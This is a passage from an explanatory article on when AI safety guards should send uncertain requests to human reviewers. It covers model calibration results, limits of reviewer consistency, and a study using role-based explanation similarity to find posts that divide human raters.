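| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 39.7% |

The last column follows from the other two. Review helped Qwen and Gemma much more than OLMo, which was often confidently wrong. Temperature scaling wouldn't have helped OLMo here, since it keeps the answers in the same order.

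No people reviewed the set-aside items, so the study shows only how accurate the remaining automatic decisions would be. Qwen got 77% of the set-aside items right by itself, so reviewers would have to do better than that on the same items to improve the whole system and be worth their cost.

That isn't guaranteed for borderline requests, because neither one reviewer nor a panel of three gives a reliable answer when raters are divided. Review can also make decisions more accurate but less consistent. Suppose a guard labels 60 of 100 uncertain requests correctly, while each reviewer would label 83 correctly, with independent mistakes. Two reviewers would still disagree on about 28 of the 100, so a trainer's request could succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday. The guard would give the same answer on both days, even if it was wrong.

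Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, looked for a better way to pick cases for review than a single score. They gave one language model five roles, such as protecting people from harm, defending free expression and applying the law. In each role, the model decided whether to keep or remove a post and explained why. The researchers then measured how similar the five explanations were. They tested this on 1,000 posts that people had already rated for hate speech:

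| Explanations | Verdicts | Posts | Average disagreement among human raters (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | At least four of five agree | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | At least four of five agree | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Split | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Split | 127 | 0.81 |

People disagreed most about posts for which the model gave similar reasons across its roles but reached different verdicts. One of these posts accused an unnamed group of "destroying everything we built". The model's explanations mentioned the degrading language and the political context in every role, but the weight given to each factor varied.

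The task was to find the quarter of posts that divided human raters most. Using both explanations and verdicts gave an F1 of 0.59, against 0.51 for the similarity of the explanations alone and 0.50 for the split in verdicts alone. A classifier trained on 200 labelled posts scored 0.56. The method needs five model calls per post, and its advantage disappeared when all five roles had the same instructions. The model's verdicts split on 762 of the 1,000 posts, so a team that reviewed every split would save little work.

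Wawer and Chudziak didn't test the method with professional moderators, and they acknowledge that raters may disagree because a post is unclear or a rater is careless. The method also finds the posts that people disagree about most, so a single reviewer's decision on them depends most on who the reviewer is. If the next available person reviewed these posts, their decisions would be doubtful too, as the automatic ones were.

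Requests that people disagree on should go to whoever owns the guideline, as disputes between raters do. Any trained reviewer can decide requests that are hard only for the guard.

A team can tell the two apart by sending one in ten of its reviewed requests to a second reviewer who can't see the first decision. If the reviewers agree on 95% of requests about fake invoices but only 60% of requests for phishing emails, they can keep handling the invoice requests, but the phishing requests need a clearer rule. Hiring more reviewers before writing that rule would only add more conflicting decisions.
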